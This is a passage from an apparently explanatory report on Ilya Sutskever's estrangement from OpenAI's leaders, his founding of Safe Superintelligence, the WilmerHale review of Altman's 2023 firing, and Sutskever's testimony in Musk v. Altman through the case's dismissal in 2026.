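Sutskever's friendships with Altman and Brockman had not really recovered. Brockman told the court in 2026 that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" before the firing. An OpenAI lawyer said the men had tried to repair the relationship but that Sutskever had been estranged from both ever since, WIRED reported. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, by October 2025 he had not spoken to Altman for ten months to a year, or to Brockman for about 15 months. His last conversation with Brockman therefore came soon after he resigned, and his last with Altman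 some months later.

### "A big new vision"

At the deposition, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI. He answered that he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He had announced that company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), on 19 June 2024, five weeks after leaving (Fortune, 2024). He told Molo that its purpose was "a new and different kind of research". Asked what that meant, he said only that he had a new idea of how to do things and wanted to try it.

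Sutskever believes that making today's language models larger brings diminishing returns, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. He thinks their main weakness is that they generalise poorly, doing very well on some tasks but failing when the setting changes. He wants a learning method closer to the brain's. This is a notable change, because he had long argued for scaling up neural networks.

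SSI planned to build a safe superintelligence without releasing any products first, so that short-term commercial pressure would not distract it. Its researchers would also not have to compete with customers for chips, as Research had competed with Applied at OpenAI. Sutskever has not said that he designed SSI with that dispute in mind, but his experience probably influenced the plan.

He still needed a great deal of hardware. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion in SSI, which 余 says was valued at about $32 billion. The deal gives SSI large-scale access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next computing platform, and should increase its compute roughly tenfold. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion and suggested that a first product might be close, which would be a move away from SSI's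 original plan.

The reason Sutskever gave under oath for leaving is believable, since he did start a company to pursue a different line of research, but it is probably incomplete. He had lost his board seat, his part in running Superalignment and his friendship with the two men who ran OpenAI, and any of these losses would have made it hard to pursue a big new idea there. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* presents SSI as the result of his years of tension with Altman, but Sutskever did not make that connection in the released testimony.

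### The WilmerHale review

The directors who left in November 2023 had agreed to go only if there was an independent investigation. On 8 December, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, oversaw the work. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

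OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the firing.

| WilmerHale's finding | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The board's statement of 17 November accurately gave its decision and reasons | Whether Altman had in fact failed to be candid |
| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or finances | Whether the directors considered dishonesty dangerous in someone building AGI |
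| The board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond | Whether a full inquiry would have confirmed the allegations |
| The board had the authority to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal" | Whether firing him was a reasonable choice |

The last finding got the most attention and is easy to overinterpret. The directors had never claimed they were obliged to fire Altman, only that they had lost confidence in him. A chief executive can repeatedly mislead colleagues without forcing the board to act, and the summary includes no finding on whether Altman did so.

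Based on the review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. Taylor said the conclusion was unanimous, so D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier, presumably agreed. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. OpenAI did not link these changes to particular complaints about Altman.

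Critics objected that OpenAI released only this summary. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, which summarises the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, WilmerHale never produced a written report. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency, and investigators at first failed to contact some key figures.

Farrow and Marantz also found a text message in which Altman proposed to Nadella that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form the new board and that "bret handles the investigation". Altman therefore had a say in who would supervise an inquiry into his own conduct. The old directors also had to accept the new ones, so this does not prove that the inquiry was biased. But it makes the lack of a written report more troubling, because outsiders cannot check how the investigators reached their conclusions.

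Sutskever gave the review only limited support. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, he said no. Asked about the investigation's integrity, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" and agreed that he could not judge it either way.

When Sutskever's deposition became public in autumn 2025, OpenAI replied that the independent review had already examined the matter. WilmerHale did interview Sutskever and look at the issues raised with the old board, but OpenAI's reply does not answer his allegations. The review's published summary does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, Murati's treatment or the conflicting promises to Sutskever and Pachocki, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell what WilmerHale thought of them.

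Taylor strongly endorsed Altman at the trial, calling him "forthright with me and the other board members". But Taylor had supervised him only since the firing, when Altman knew that a board had once dismissed him for a lack of candour. Taylor's experience is useful evidence about Altman's later conduct but provides little evidence about how he behaved before the firing in 2023.

### His criticism of the process

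Sutskever's own criticisms of the firing were similar to WilmerHale's. In the deposition he said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. At the trial he also faulted his fellow directors for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", WIRED reported.

WIRED's account does not identify the advice. He may have meant the legal advice that, according to Farrow and Marantz, the directors were following when they said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid. If so, Sutskever was complaining about how the board explained the firing, not about the firing itself.

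Sutskever's explanation for the rush is too kind to himself. He shared the fear of discovery that made the directors hurry, and he had not checked most of his own memo. More experienced directors would still have faced a conflict between speed and care, because a longer inquiry would have increased the risk of exposure. But they might have handled that conflict better, for example by having outside lawyers check the documents before the vote instead of afterwards.

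WIRED's headline that Sutskever "stands by" his role in the firing is roughly right. He confirmed his charges against Altman and told the jury he had supported dismissal because executives who lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal". But there is no report that he said he would vote the same way again, and he has never withdrawn his November 2023 statement that he regretted taking part in the board's actions. He seems to believe that the complaints were true and that the attempt to act on them went badly.

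### Who ends up in charge of AGI

In the deposition Sutskever also said that, "with very few exceptions", the person in charge of a company that builds AGI will probably be very good at handling power. He compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians competing to lead a country. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone people would describe as a saint to get the job, and that it was "worth trying".

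Sutskever made a similar point to Farrow and Marantz. He said that anyone building such a technology "bears a heavy burden", but that the person who reaches such a position is often "interested in power, a politician, someone who likes it".

This view is hard to reconcile with firing Altman for dishonesty, which rested on the assumption that the board could replace him with someone more trustworthy. By 2025 Sutskever thought that competition for such jobs tends to select people who are good at winning power, so removing one of them may only make room for another. He introduced this as his view "right now", which suggests that it had changed. He would have had good reason to change it after November 2023, when he watched Altman defeat a board that had every legal right to dismiss him.

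His later view does not excuse Altman. Someone can be skilled at acquiring power without lying to colleagues, and Sutskever never withdrew the accusation that Altman lied. The view does weaken the case for relying on a board to choose a good leader, but it doesn't suggest an alternative. Sutskever himself leads a company trying to build superintelligence, and in the released pages nobody asked him whether the view applies to him too. He may consider himself an exception, or he may think that pursuing research without products reduces the temptation to play politics.

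### His defence of OpenAI against Musk

Musk's lawyers called Sutskever as a witness in May 2026, but his testimony helped both sides. Because he held shares in OpenAI, Musk's lawyers had asked to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them question him more aggressively. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, but gave lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI extra freedom in questioning him because of his "unique position".

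Sutskever's testimony supported Musk's case in some ways. He confirmed his own charges against Altman and described Superalignment's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", which made the company's decision to close the team look worse. But he also testified in OpenAI's favor that nobody had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit, and that its leaders had agreed that it needed a for-profit arm because donations could not pay for enough computing power.

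When the judge asked how more computing had helped, Sutskever compared the improvement to "the difference between an ant and a cat", and added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." He summed up his defence of the company by saying, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," Wang reported.

Most of this is consistent. A witness can honestly say both that Altman lied to his executives in 2023 and that OpenAI broke no promise to Musk. Sutskever had also wanted a for-profit in 2017, though not one that Musk controlled. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman likewise told the jury that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, so he and Sutskever still agreed on this point. Sutskever's own company also depends on investors, so he has followed the same reasoning since leaving OpenAI.

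His line about the mission is harder to reconcile with his defence of the firing. He had told the staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission, and it could do that duty only because OpenAI's structure put the board above the investors. If the structure matters less than the mission, so does the board's authority over Altman, which was the only formal check on him that Sutskever had managed to use.

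Sutskever could reply that the board's check on Altman had failed, because the board could remove him but not keep him out. He may have concluded that the structure offered little protection. Helen Toner had also put the mission first in November 2023, but she was willing to consider losing the company for it. Sutskever was willing to change the legal structure for the mission, but he did not think the mission could survive without the company.

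His OpenAI shares also gave him a financial reason to see it this way. But he held the same view of fundraising in 2017, long before the shares were worth billions, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How *Musk v. Altman* ended

Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning that they had used money he gave for a public purpose for something else, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, OpenAI turned back into a nonprofit, and its nonprofit arm paid a sum reported variously as between $130 billion and $150 billion. OpenAI answered that his donations had come with no conditions and that he had known about its plans all along.

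On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, and he had made his last contribution four years before filing. The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected it, but she agreed with the jury and dismissed the case, WMOT (2026) reported.

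The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), and did not decide whether Musk's allegations were true. Musk called the result a technicality and said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

The outcome did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. Musk had not asked the court to decide that, and the time limit concerned events years before the dismissal. Altman's integrity took up hours of testimony, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes, because each side wanted the jury to distrust the other's main witness. Even if the case had continued, the jury would have decided whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him. It could have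 ruled for either side whether or not it believed Sutskever's memo.

Sutskever seems not to have spoken publicly about the firing since his appearance on 11 May 2026. Later news about him has concerned SSI's research and its deal with Nvidia.
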